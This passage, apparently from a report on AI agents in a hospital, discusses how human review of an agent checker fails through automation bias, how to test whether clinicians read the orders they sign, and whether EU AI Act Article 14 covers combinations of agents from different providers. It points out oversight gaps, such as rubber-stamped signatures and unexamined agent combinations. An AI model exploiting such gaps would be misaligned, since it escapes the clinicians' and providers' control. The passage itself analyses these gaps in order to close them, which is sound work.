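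Combining a checker with human review can backfire. Suppose the hospital puts the checker with shared blind spots in front of a clinician who used to read every order, and the clinician comes to trust it and reads only one in ten. Even if the checker's and clinician's mistakes are unrelated, the error rate rises from 0.2% to about 1.1% (0.012 × 0.91). With the better checker and the same reading habits, it would be only 0.09%. The hospital therefore needs to know how good the checker is before its staff rely on it.

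Fewer and clearer requests should help. Muruaga's system scores how irreversible, far-reaching and sensitive an action is, and asks for approval only when the score passes a threshold. The approval screen can highlight what has changed, so that the clinician sees "twice a day → once a day" instead of a full page. The hospital can also measure how often clinicians read the orders they sign by occasionally inserting a fake order with an obvious error, which the dispensing software would never release. If clinicians sign half of these, their signatures on real orders are much weaker evidence of review than the records suggest.

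### Does the EU's oversight duty reach groups of agents?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is similar to the problem of people approving requests without reading them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) lists competent human oversight among the duties of organisations that use such systems.

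The duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates the amendment to 24 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. National Law Review counts medical devices among those products, so the later date would probably apply to a doctor agent that qualifies as a medical device.

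Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene. It does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand, so a hospital could comply with it while its agents amended orders without a signature. Its closest equivalent to separation of duties is a rule for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and a checker agent could not count as one of them.

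The duty also applies to a single AI system, and the Act has no rule for a group of systems from different companies. The doctor agent's provider would have to make that agent easy to oversee, but the pharmacy agent might not count as high-risk if it only manages stock and releases orders that others have approved. Each provider could then meet its obligations without anyone examining what the two agents do together. A hospital that connects them and changes what they are for may itself become a provider, responsible for the combination. Whether connecting them is enough would depend on the facts, and a court would probably have to decide. Until then, the rule that a signature must match the order has to come from prescribing law or from the hospital.
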